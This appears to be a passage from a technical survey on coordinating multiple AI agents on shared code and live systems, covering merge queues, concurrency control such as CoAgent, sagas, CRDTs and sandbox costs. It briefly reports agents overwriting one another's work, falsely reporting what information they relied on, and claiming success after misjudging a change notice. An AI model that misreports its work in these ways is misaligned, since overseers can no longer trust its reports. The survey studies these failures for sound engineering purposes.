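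The percentages are open to question. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken when evaluating *Relic*, a system that turns recurring problems in a team of agents into enforced rules. Faulty tasks lower every arrangement's score, so comparisons on the same tasks are more reliable than the absolute figures. On 47 tasks for which both used the same model, Relic solved 28 and a single agent solved 26, so the rules at best made up for the performance lost by working in a pair.

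A harder test shows that the gap persists with a newer model. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues wrote 155 pairs of requests for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). Each pair is written as if two developers had given tasks to their agents without knowing of each other. In 85 pairs, the two requests call for edits to the same code that are incompatible with each other, although a third solution can satisfy both. In the other 70, the two pieces of code have to use a common interface. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted 85 of the 155 pairs, beside those from the earlier benchmark. In a hand-off, the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code.

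| Tasks | Model | One agent does both | Two in parallel | Another arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench, January | GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | About 25% | |
| CooperBench, May | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | Lead merges: 61% |
| Competing edits | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% | Hand-off: 54% |
| Common interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% | Hand-off: 77% |

Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern with three open models from Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. They kept only pairs that require coordination, so the results don't measure how often ordinary requests fail.

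In 58% of the parallel-run failures on tasks with competing edits, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets. Nearly all of these failures produced a Git conflict. On tasks with common interfaces, 53% of the failures merged cleanly, but the agents had chosen different names, inputs or forms of data, creating semantic conflicts that Git could not report.

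### Merging one branch at a time

Many projects use a merge queue, a program that adds finished branches to the main branch in order and tests each result. Suppose the login agent's branch is ahead of the search agent's:

1. The queue merges the login branch with the main branch in a temporary copy and runs all the tests.
2. If they pass, this version becomes the new main branch.
3. The queue merges the search branch with the new version and runs the tests again. The search agent's earlier tests don't count, because they ran without the login agent's changes.
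4. If Git reports a conflict or a test fails, the main branch stays as it was and the search branch goes back to its author. The search agent brings the new main branch into its worktree, repairs its code and submits it again.

CAID's manager agent follows much the same procedure. This procedure traces a failure to one branch and ensures that the main branch always passes its tests.

The queue limits how fast a team can work. If the tests take ten minutes and the queue tests one branch at a time, it can accept at most six branches an hour, while 20 agents that each finish a task every half hour produce 40. The queue could test ten branches together, but if each has an independent 95% chance of passing, the whole batch passes only 60% of the time. After a failure, the queue has to split the batch to find the faulty branch. It could also run separate tests for several branches at once, assuming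 in each test that the branches ahead will pass, but one failure then invalidates the tests of the branches behind it. Approval by a single agent can be slower still, which is why Cursor dropped its integrating agent.

It makes sense to return a conflict to the agent that made the later change, because that agent knows what its own code is for. But it may not know the purpose of the code already in the main branch. In the hand-offs that Mediratta and colleagues studied, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of cases with competing edits. When the agents could see the history of earlier edits, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of all hand-offs. The agents often mistook each other's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. A queue gives some protection by rerunning the first agent's tests, provided that the second agent can't change them. Describing the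 first agent's task to the second agent would probably help too.

Starting from another agent's finished code works better than repairing a merge afterwards. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents made competing edits in parallel, ordinary Git merging gave a success rate of 14%, and using a model to resolve conflicts raised it only to 16%. When one agent handed its finished code to the next, the rate was 54%. In a small trial, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) found that agents working in sequence with an agreed interface solved eight of 14 closely connected tasks, compared with two or three for agents working at the same time.

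None of these experiments tested a merge queue with repeated attempts. Such a queue lies between the two arrangements, because the later agent has already written its code but can still revise it after reading the earlier agent's.

### Why passing tests are not enough

A queue stops a semantic conflict only if a test fails because of it. In the timeout example, the login agent updates the test of session_timeout() to expect 1,800,000. Tests often use stand-ins for functions to stay fast and independent, and the search agent tests its warning with a stand-in for session_timeout() that returns 1800. After the merge, both tests pass, but the warning still comes 21 days late.

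Even a test that runs the faulty line can miss the error, for example if it loads the search page with the real function but checks only that the page appears. To catch the error, a test has to use the real function, simulate a user who has been idle for 29 minutes and check that the warning is there. Neither agent had a particular reason to write this test, because each saw only one of the two changes.

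People or models that knew both tasks prepared the tests in these experiments. Ordinary projects often have no test for the combination of two new changes, so they would miss some faulty merges that failed the tests in these studies. Testing each agent's work separately is a poor substitute. Mediratta and colleagues let parallel agents check their code against the official tests for their own requests, but when the edits competed, only 38% of the pairs succeeded together. A single agent with the tests for both requests succeeded 98% of the time.

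Developers can turn some semantic conflicts into errors that are hard to miss. If the login agent had used a new name, session_timeout_ms(), for the function that returns milliseconds and removed the old name, the search agent's call would have failed the first time a test ran it with the real code. In a language that checks types before a program runs, separate types for seconds and milliseconds would have stopped the merged code from compiling. These measures work for units, names and inputs, but they would not help with the changed service addresses described earlier, because the old and new addresses have the same form.

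## Can conflicts be detected and repaired while agents run?

Agents that share a running system with real users, such as a Kubernetes cluster or a production database, have to settle their conflicts while they work. Git lets agents edit separate copies of code and merge them later, but no tool can merge two versions of a running system after the agents finish. An agent repairing a live service also has to see what each change does before it decides on the next, so it can't save its changes for the end.

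Database engineers make programs either wait for each other or start over after a conflict. Lyu and colleagues tested both methods on agents, along with a third in which a program notifies an agent of what has changed and the agent corrects its own work. They built the third method into a system called CoAgent, which they released in June 2026.

### How to tell whether a run was correct

Lyu and colleagues count a run as correct if it is serializable, and they require both the final state and everything the agents read to match the same serial order.

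A precedence graph makes this easier to check. It has a point for each agent. Whenever two agents use the same object and at least one of them changes it, an arrow goes from the agent that acted first to the other. The arrow means the first agent must also come first in any equivalent serial order.

Suppose the login agent reads a settings file and the search agent changes it afterwards. The graph then has an arrow from the login agent to the search agent, and the run is consistent with the login agent going first. If the search agent had also read the list of page addresses before the login agent changed it, there would be a second arrow in the other direction. Each agent would then have to come before the other, so neither order would be possible. The canary collision on the Kubernetes cluster had the same circle, because each agent read something before the other changed it.

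A run whose graph has no cycle is serializable. A run with a cycle may still be harmless, for instance if one of the writes left the value unchanged, so the test is stricter than necessary. But a program can apply it without knowing what the agents were trying to do.

### Waiting and starting over

Two-phase locking prevents circular conflicts by making agents wait. An agent takes a shared lock, which other readers can also hold, before it reads an object, and an exclusive lock before it changes one. It keeps all its locks until it finishes. If agents deadlock, the system picks one, undoes its work and restarts it.

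Under optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks. The system records what each agent reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, it publishes the writes. Otherwise it discards them and the agent starts over. Cursor's optimistic writes applied a similar check to a single file.

Locking and restarting both suit database programs that finish in milliseconds. An agent's locks may block other agents for minutes or hours, and restarting an agent discards all the model's reasoning up to that point.

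Agents tend to read many objects, which worsens the drawbacks of both optimistic control and two-phase locking. Suppose others change each object once every ten hours on average. By the earlier formula for stale reads, P = 1 − e^(−λT), an agent that reads five objects and takes three minutes has a 2.5% chance that one of them changes before it finishes. For an agent that reads 200 objects and takes ten minutes, the chance is 96%. This second agent would need about 28 attempts on average to succeed under optimistic control, or would hold 200 locks for ten minutes under two-phase locking.

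Neither optimistic control nor two-phase locking suits live systems well, even if speed doesn't matter. Optimistic control holds changes in a private buffer, but a command to a cluster takes effect when the agent runs it. Two-phase locking needs a way to undo the work of an agent that it cancels, and a cluster has no general undo command.

### Telling an agent what has changed

CoAgent lets agents go ahead and corrects the results. It is middleware, a program that sits between the agents and the system they work on, and every tool call passes through it. Each tool declares which objects it reads and which it changes. Here is how CoAgent handled the canary case:

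1. Before the agents start, CoAgent fixes their order. The repair agent comes first and the canary agent second. The order decides whose changes each agent should see, but both start working at once.
2. The canary agent reads the image of the geo service. CoAgent gives each reader the value that agents up to its own place in the order have left. The repair agent has not changed anything yet, so the canary agent gets the bad image and carries on.
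3. The canary agent creates its deployment. The change takes effect immediately, and CoAgent stores an inverse, a script that can undo it.
4. If the repair agent now lists the deployments, CoAgent leaves out the canary, because it belongs to an agent later in the order.
5. After 15.7 seconds, the repair agent restores geo's image. CoAgent knows that the canary agent read the old value and adds a notice to its context with the object's name and new value.
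6. At its next step, the canary agent reads geo again and decides that only the image of its new deployment depended on the old value. It changes that image with one command and keeps the rest.

The cluster ended up as if the repair agent had finished before the canary agent began. The correction came 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change. Under optimistic control, the canary agent took about 29 seconds to discard its work and redo it.

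The model decides how to respond to the notice. Lyu and colleagues argue that an ordinary database program can't determine whether a change matters to it, so the database has to block or restart it every time. A language model can ignore a harmless change, or replace one outdated value without repeating the whole task.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) offers some evidence that many stale reads do little harm. S-Bus is middleware that rejects an agent's write if something the agent read has changed. In 600 runs, each agent wrote its own part of a shared project and read common reference material. A language model judged the results coherent whether or not that material was out of date. Restarting an agent every time the material changed would often have wasted its work.

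### Why notices go in only one direction

A simpler design would tell every agent about every relevant change, but Lyu and colleagues show that the agents' updates can then go on forever. In their example, x and y both start at 16, and one agent has to set x to half of y while the other has to set y to half of x.

| Step | Notices in both directions | Notices only to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
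| Start | x = 16, y = 16 | x = 16, y = 16 |
| Both agents write | x = 8, y = 8 | x = 8, y = 8 |
| Agents respond to notices | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 8, y = 4 |
| Agents respond again | x = 2, y = 2 | Finished |

When both agents are notified of each other's changes, each correction makes the other agent's answer out of date, so the agents are stuck in a livelock. They can stop only if x is half of y and y is half of x, which is true only when both are zero, and repeated halving never reaches zero.

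With a fixed order, the first agent gets no notice of the second agent's changes, so it sets x to 8 and finishes. The second agent is notified that x is now 8, sets y to 4 and finishes too. The outcome is the same as if the first agent had finished before the second began. Adding agents doesn't bring back the problem, because notices only go from earlier agents to later ones and so can't form a cycle.

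A finished agent may have to resume work if an earlier agent makes a late change. The run ends only when every agent has finished and handled all its notices.

### Late writes and irreversible actions

Sometimes an agent changes an object after an agent later in the agreed order has changed it. CoAgent's response depends on the kind of change. Suppose the later agent has set the number of copies of a service to five, and the earlier agent then tries to set it to three. In the agreed order, five would have replaced three anyway, so CoAgent records the late write but does not change the cluster.

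If the second agent had instead added two copies to whatever was there, CoAgent would have to use the stored inverse to remove them, apply the first agent's change and then add the two copies again.

CoAgent has to prepare for an undo before making a change, because it can't restore a deleted database without a saved copy. Every tool that changes something therefore has three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third is the undo script.

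Some actions cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer or making a payment. CoAgent refuses such a call until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. By then, no earlier agent can make a change that would have affected the action. The first agent in the order never has to wait, but a slow agent near the front can delay these actions for every agent behind it.

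### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues tried each method ten times on each of the ten task pairs described earlier, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model. The canary column gives the time for one run of that pair.

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Tokens compared with one agent at a time | Deadlocks or restarts per trial | Canary pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 1 | None | 50.2 s |
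| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | None | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks | 53.1 s |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | None | 32.8 s |

Uncoordinated agents were the fastest but passed only 13% of the time. They finished only about 1.5 times as fast as agents run one at a time, because the two tasks in a pair differ in length. CoAgent kept most of that speedup, and its correctness was within 5% of running the agents one at a time.

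Two-phase locking gained almost nothing because both agents began by reading widely and so held many shared locks. When each tried to change something the other had read, they deadlocked. In the canary run, this happened after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled the canary agent, which spent about 21 seconds suspended and had to start over.

The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so these results describe heavy contention. On unrelated tasks, locks would seldom block anyone and optimistic control would seldom restart an agent, so CoAgent's advantage would shrink. Every trial also used only two agents. The protocol allows more, but the experiment didn't test how well it works when, for example, 20 agents keep causing each other to revise their work.

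The optimistic method in this comparison may also be weaker than necessary because it restarts an agent's whole task. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing tasks into shorter transactions, or saving the model's internal state so that it can resume from an earlier point instead of starting over. The paper is also inconsistent about what it tested. According to the set-up description, the system restarts an agent at the first conflict, but in the canary run the agent finished its work before the check failed, which wasted about 32 seconds, more than an earlier restart would have.

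Other tests suggest that optimistic control adds little overhead when there is little work to repeat. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) measured a related database method, serializable snapshot isolation, in 155 pairs of sessions with GPT-4o-mini. The overhead was about one repeated model response per restart, and roughly nothing when there were no restarts. Locking used no extra tokens but dropped 40.7% of the operations in a synthetic test.

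Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, likewise found that optimistic control did about as well as their own system in a test that combined conflicts and faults. With a tenth of calls failing, 82% of optimistic runs ended cleanly, compared with 84% for Atomix. Agents in that test paused only briefly between reading and writing. Locking each call separately was nearly useless in their tests, because the agent released the lock while it planned its next step, which let another agent change the data.

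The best method depends on how often agents conflict and how much work a restart would discard. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes ATCC, a database system that learns when to switch between locks and optimistic concurrency control.

### What CoAgent's guarantee depends on

Lyu and colleagues prove that a CoAgent run is serializable once all the agents have finished, but the proof depends on assumptions about the tools and the models. It also assumes that each agent would succeed if it ran alone, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that misunderstands its task.

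#### Complete declarations

CoAgent can warn an agent only about objects that the agent's tools have declared. If a tool declares a change to one deployment but also changes another, agents that read the second deployment get no notice. Such side effects are common on a cluster, where Kubernetes responds to one change by making others.

Atomix also relies on declarations, and Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with incorrect ones. When tools declared too few objects, there were 66 correctness violations in 200 trials. Declaring too many objects is safer, since it only makes agents wait more often.

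Khan tried to avoid declarations by logging what agents fetched over HTTP. The log for a given step captured only 26.1% of the information agents relied on in that step. Keeping the log for a whole session seemed to raise coverage to 99.8%, but that figure used the agents' own reports of what they had relied on, and a third to a half of those reports were false. Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

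CoAgent avoids this problem by not giving agents a general command line. They can use only registered tools, and a separate agent called the ToolSmith builds new ones on request. The ToolSmith may read the live system but not change it. Because the ToolSmith is a language model, the guarantee also depends on how it interprets each command.

In a separate experiment on 71 cluster tasks, the ToolSmith built a library of 25 tools. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, while agents with an ordinary command line solved 45, and the agents with the tools took 20% less time. Restricting the agents evidently didn't keep them from doing the work. But the library carried over from task to task, and Lyu and colleagues say it gave agents hints about earlier faults that the command-line agents didn't have. The experiment didn't test conflicts between agents.

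Most existing tools would need similar work. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets tools carry short labels describing their behaviour. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight kinds of error between agents and outside services and finds that, for each one, the standard labels can't fully express what a system would need to prevent it.

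CoAgent also doesn't detect changes made outside it, so if an engineer edits the cluster by hand, it sends no notice. *When AI Agents Commit* makes the general point that such a system's guarantee covers only what passes through the program that enforces it.

#### Working inverses

Each of the ToolSmith's 12 tools for changing the cluster had an undo script that ran. But an undo can restore a setting without reversing what happened in the meantime. For example, if a service ran the wrong image for ten seconds, restoring the right image doesn't correct the wrong answers its users received during that time.

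CoAgent guarantees the right state only at the end. Until then, customers use the same live system that the agents are still correcting. CoAgent may even briefly undo a correct change so that an earlier agent can run a query that needs the live system, and then ask the agent that made it whether to make the change again. That may be acceptable on a test cluster, but on a payment system it could be worse than waiting.

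The undo can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that it is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and depends on other things working. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted since. CoAgent's fixed order addresses this coordination problem, provided that every inverse works.

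#### Correct judgement

In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice and wrongly decided it didn't matter. With so few trials, the true rate for these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they tested only one model on these pairs.

The risk grows with the number of notices. If an agent had a 5% chance of misjudging each notice, independently each time, it would have about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten notices. A mistake would also be hard to spot, because the agent would still report success, as it did without CoAgent.

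One remedy is to check a repair before it takes effect. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for AI-generated workflows, a proposed repair must pass the same checks as the original plan. These checks can catch a bad repair if it breaks a rule someone has written. If an agent ignores a notice and proposes no repair, the problem would be caught only if the rules also cover the state the agent left behind. A rule that every canary must use the same image as its service would have caught the problem here.

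### Compensating for a failed step

Database engineers introduced sagas in 1987 for tasks that take too long to run as a single transaction. A saga splits the task into steps that take effect one at a time and pairs each with a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied this to teams of agents. In one example, the agents book a trip in five steps: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. A planning agent revises the affected part of the trip, and the user approves the revision before booking resumes.

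CoAgent uses the same kind of inverse to put conflicting changes in order, while SagaLLM uses it to clean up after a failure. SagaLLM doesn't stop other agents from acting on a booking that it later cancels. Suppose it books a hotel's last room and cancels five minutes later. In the meantime, a second agent finds the hotel full and pays for a more expensive hotel. The cancellation frees the room, but the second agent has already paid. Chang and Geng acknowledge that they relax isolation in return for flexibility.

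Chang and Geng's experiments didn't test this kind of conflict. In March 2025, they gave four language models two planning problems, each with and without an unexpected disruption. In one problem, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and the disruption was an accident that tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport although he had already been there, which supports keeping a permanent record of completed actions. Chang and Geng say only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but the schedule they print for OpenAI's o1 also gets everyone there on time. They object that o1's schedule is more cautious than necessary. They give no success rates over repeated runs.

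Compensation can't undo a sent email, so Atomix delays outgoing emails. When an agent arranges a trip, it books the flight and hotel immediately because those bookings can be canceled. When it tries to send the confirmation email, Atomix queues the message and tells the agent it is queued. Atomix sends the email only after the agent has finished the whole group of calls and no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. If the flight booking fails before then, Atomix cancels the bookings and deletes the email.

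Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a booking had failed or another agent had changed the data. All the methods delivered every email in a matching set of 500 valid ones.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
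| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |

The last row shows how much depends on someone labelling the tool correctly. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails once the researchers had written special code to connect them to the email tool. However, Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If a payment keeps failing after Atomix has released an email, Atomix can only report what was sent.

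Several other systems from 2026 also delay actions until they have checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) holds back all of a task's outside effects until it has checked the combined result. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a task as complete only if its results meet stated conditions, and otherwise has the system undo or compensate for it. *ATM* decides whether to allow a change to a code repository before an agent writes it. *POLAR* (2026) describes the STRATUS system, which instead lets its agents act, records what they did, and reverses it if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse.

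This kind of delay doesn't work when an agent needs to see the real effect of an action before it can continue. An email to a customer can wait until the end of a task, but an agent looking for a fault in a cluster has to restart the service and see what happens.

### Data that merges itself

Agents writing a shared document can avoid both locks and undo scripts by using a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. A CRDT has built-in rules for combining changes, so every copy ends up the same whatever order the changes arrive in. Some shared text editors use CRDTs. If two people type at the same place, the editor keeps both pieces of text and puts them in the same order on every screen.

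*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used this method for up to five agents writing a small web application in one shared document. One agent first writes an outline with gaps marked "TODO". The others claim the gaps, fill them in and see each other's code as it appears. To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that its name is still there. If two agents write their names at once, the CRDT keeps the same one on every copy.

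Like a faulty lock, that claim can let two agents take the same gap if a rival's name arrives after the check. Pugachev gives 50 milliseconds as the typical time for a change to reach the other agents, and 200 milliseconds for the slowest 5%.

Pugachev gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six tasks and ran each 50 times with parallel agents and 50 times with the same steps in sequence.

| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
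|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel agents were 13.1% slower overall, and they wrote much more code in the three tasks where they were slower. Pugachev concludes that the extra code, rather than coordination, caused most of the delay, because the parallel agents were faster per character in five of the six tasks. But writing code faster doesn't help a user who asked for a timer if the agents write twice as much of it. Some of the extra code may also come from poor coordination, if agents wrote their own versions of things they could have shared, and the experiment can't separate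 these causes.

The CRDT guarantees that merges succeed, and none failed in the 600 runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the merged code makes sense. If two agents each declare a variable with the same name, the document keeps both declarations and the program may not compile. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs and estimated that 5% to 10% had semantic conflicts such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Any average of those two rates would be at least 20%, so the true frequency is unclear.

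Keeping every agent's changes can even make a shared text worse. Khan had several agents write one text together, in 180 runs with and without S-Bus's protection against overwriting. With the protection, every contribution survived, but all the final texts contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% when agents overwrote each other's work without it. Khan recommends S-Bus only where each agent has its own part to write, and says that agents writing the same text should take turns.

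## What does isolation cost, and how are the layers combined?

Isolation takes start-up time, memory and disk space, and it can slow down programs that read and write many files. Even agents with fully separate files still compete for the same processor and memory.

### Start-up time, memory and speed

The figures in the table below come from different tests on different machines, so only large gaps mean much. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compared their own command sandbox with Docker on a Linux computer with 8 GB of memory, using a command that only prints text. They also list times for bubblewrap, gVisor and Firecracker without describing how they were measured. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on gVisor in a healthcare system, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) takes its Firecracker boot time from earlier research. The figures marked "vendor" come from *What is gVisor*, by the cloud hosting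 company Northflank.

| Boundary | Start-up | Added memory | File-heavy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | 6 ms (Sandlock), about 30 ms (bubblewrap, method not described) | No figure | No figure |
| Ordinary container | About 260 ms (Docker) | Minimal (vendor) | No slowdown (vendor) |
| gVisor | About 200 ms (method not described) | Low (vendor) | Sequential reads 20–40% slower |
| MicroVM | Low hundreds of ms, 125–300 ms (vendor) | Under 5 to 10 MiB (vendor) | Near normal speed (vendor) |

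Start-up time matters most if every command gets a new sandbox, as Wang and Zheng intended with Sandlock. At 30 commands a minute, starting a Docker container each time would take about eight seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would take 0.2 seconds. A container that lasts for the whole task starts only once.

Preparing the files can take far longer than starting the isolation boundary itself. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded Claude Code on 144 programming tasks that typically lasted 5 to 11 minutes. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, not counting downloads. Most of that time went to adjusting file ownership in the container images, which averaged 3.5 GB.

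gVisor slows file-heavy work because it intercepts every request a program makes to the kernel. In a post about its use at the Chinese financial company Ant, gVisor (2021) put the cost of interception at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary Linux call. If installing a project's libraries takes a million system calls, interception alone adds about 0.8 seconds. gVisor has since shortened the path for opening files, as Edera, which sells a competing product, acknowledges. gVisor's *Production guide* still warns that file-heavy and network-heavy programs slow down, while programs that mainly calculate hardly do.

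This slowdown is small for most coding agents. Tool calls took 13–24% of the time in the tasks Zheng and colleagues recorded, so even if every call took 40% longer, a task would take at most about 10% longer.

The vendor's memory figure for a microVM presumably covers only the program that runs the virtual machine. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* explains that "micro" describes this program, not what runs inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's kernel, the agent and its tests also need memory. Virtual machines are also slow to return memory they no longer need. According to *ParaCell* (2026), containers based on them are hard to resize quickly without leaving memory idle when an agent's needs rise and fall sharply.

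### Disk space for four agents

Suppose a project has 2 GB of working files, 1 GB of Git history and 3 GB of installed libraries, and four agents each need a copy.

| Kind of copy | Calculation in GB | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four clones | 4 × (2 + 1 + 3) | 24 GB |
| Four worktrees | 1 + 4 × (2 + 3) | 21 GB |
| Four copy-on-write copies with 100 MB of changes each | 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 × 0.1 | 6.4 GB |

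Worktrees save only 3 GB because they share the history but not the libraries, which take up the most space. If all four worktrees could share one read-only set of libraries, the total would fall to 12 GB. The developer's own folder would add 6 GB to the total for clones or 5 GB to the total for worktrees. The copy-on-write total already includes that folder, because it serves as the shared base.

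The 100 MB has to include everything the system copies, which can be much more than the agent edits. BranchFS copies a whole file the first time it is changed, so changing one line of a 500 MB file uses another 500 MB. An agent that reinstalls all the libraries adds 3 GB. Reading can also be slower. Wang and Zheng measured sequential reads through BranchFS at 19% of normal speed, or 82% with a setting that lets unmodified files bypass it.

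*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) measured how much time and disk space copy-on-write saves in environments for training agents that operate computers. A new Docker environment took 12.3 seconds to start and used 6.6 GiB of disk space, while a copy-on-write environment took 1.7 seconds and used 12.5 MiB.

### Competing for processor and memory

Separate containers and copies don't add capacity to the machine. If the agents' commands need more processor time than it has, the kernel divides the time among them and they all slow down. If they need more memory than it has, the kernel may have to end a process to free some.

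Memory was a tighter limit than processor time in the tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded. The agents used less than 14% of one processor core on average. Claude Code itself needed about 185 MB of memory, but test runs and installations often raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme task, on a medical-imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB.

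Such short peaks make a fixed limit hard to choose. The 2 GB in Anthropic's sample configuration would have been too little for that task, but more than 90% of a 4 GB limit would have gone unused most of the time. If the kernel terminates the agent itself, the agent loses its context and may not repeat its earlier solution. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and the agent solved it differently each time, taking between 222 and 402 seconds.

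An agent also takes up memory while it waits for its model. Guo and colleagues describe TimeTravelContainer, which can write an idle branch's private memory to disk and load it again on demand.

### ToolSched: letting heavy commands wait

Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSched*, address small shared machines, such as a server on which each member of a team runs agents. An agent in a container normally doesn't know that the others exist. If its command fails for lack of memory, it may keep trying, which makes the shortage worse. The researchers' prototype delays some commands so that fewer heavy ones run at once:

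1. The agent sends each shell command to ToolSched with an estimate of the memory, processor time and disk traffic it needs. It also states whether the command is safe to repeat.
2. ToolSched corrects the estimate by comparing up to 256 earlier estimates with what the commands actually used. If commands have typically used a tenth of the estimated memory, an estimate of 2 GB becomes 200 MB.
3. The command waits until that much memory is free, and ToolSched reserves the memory until the command ends.
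4. ToolSched is less strict about processor time and disk traffic, since a shortage of these only slows commands down. It allows one command to take the total over the limit, so that large commands don't wait forever.
5. If memory still runs out, ToolSched stops a command, favouring those that have far exceeded their estimate and have not run for long. It puts the command back in the queue with at least twice the estimate. If the command isn't safe to repeat, ToolSched first restores the container's files from a snapshot.

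The researchers tested this on an eight-core computer with 4 GB of memory, using 75 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems. They left out 14 other tasks that the model, GLM-5.2, had failed to finish in time.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 |
| Peak needs reserved for each task | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 |
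| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 |

ToolSched completed 29.4% more commands per second than running everything at once. Most of that gain came from the 11 tasks that no longer failed. The figures imply that it completed about 24% more commands in 4% less time. It took less than half as long as reserving each task's peak needs. Only nine of its 1,946 commands needed a restored container.

Zou and colleagues have not yet published statistics from repeated runs, and 75 tasks on 4 GB is far more crowded than four agents on a developer's computer. They report a 148.4% improvement in machine utilization in the abstract but 142.9–181.4% in the conclusion, and the latter agrees with their measurements of memory and processor use.

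If ToolSched stops a command that has already added a record to a remote database, restoring the container doesn't remove the record, so running the command again may add a duplicate.

### When a busy neighbour looks like a bug

Suppose the login agent edits the login page and runs a test that starts the web server and waits up to five seconds for a reply. The server normally replies after two seconds. This time, the other agents are compiling code, so the server gets only a third of the processor time it needs. It takes six seconds to reply, and the test fails with a timeout.

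The agent's context now contains its own edit followed by a failed test. The container hides the other agents' processes, so the agent has no obvious sign that the machine was busy. It will probably look for the fault in its edit, and may undo a correct change or add code for a problem that doesn't exist. Every further test run adds to the load.

Agents often repeat tests even when they don't share a machine with other agents. In the recordings by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks, and GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 97%.

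Contention can also distort a test that passes. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that requests ten processor cores to measure a program's speed but mostly gets six, and may blame its program for the slowdown. The researchers scored solutions to 32 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make algorithms faster, on a crowded machine and on one with reserved resources. Crowding changed the scores of identical code by an average of +77%, with a standard deviation of 278%. That spread leaves the average uncertain by about 50 percentage points, but it would be enough on its own to keep an agent from telling whether its code had improved or its neighbours' activity had changed.

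TideSand holds back the model's reply until the machine has room for the next tool call. It reduced the average change to −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%. The agent hasn't started the tool call during this wait, so the delay can't make the call time out. ToolSched delays commands agents have already issued, so time in its queue could count towards a time limit in the harness.

The harness can rerun a failed test while the other agents are paused. If the test passes, contention probably caused the failure, but the code may still have a fault. According to gVisor's blog, a program that fails only under gVisor may contain a check-then-act error that slower system calls expose. When a command runs out of memory, AgentCgroup reports the peak memory use to the agent, so it can try a smaller test instead of changing its code.

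### Four agents on one repository

Suppose four agents work on the 6 GB project described above, a web application with a test database. The machine has eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and the developer reserves 4 GB of the memory for other programs.

| Layer | Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | An up-to-date container for each agent, without root, the home folder or the container engine's socket | An agent stops another's processes or reads the SSH keys | Hostile code escapes through a kernel flaw |
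| Private copy | A clone for each agent | Agents overwrite or test each other's unfinished code | An agent relies on code that another has since changed |
| Ports and databases | Separate ports and a test database in each container | One test run empties tables that another is using | Agents write conflicting database migrations |
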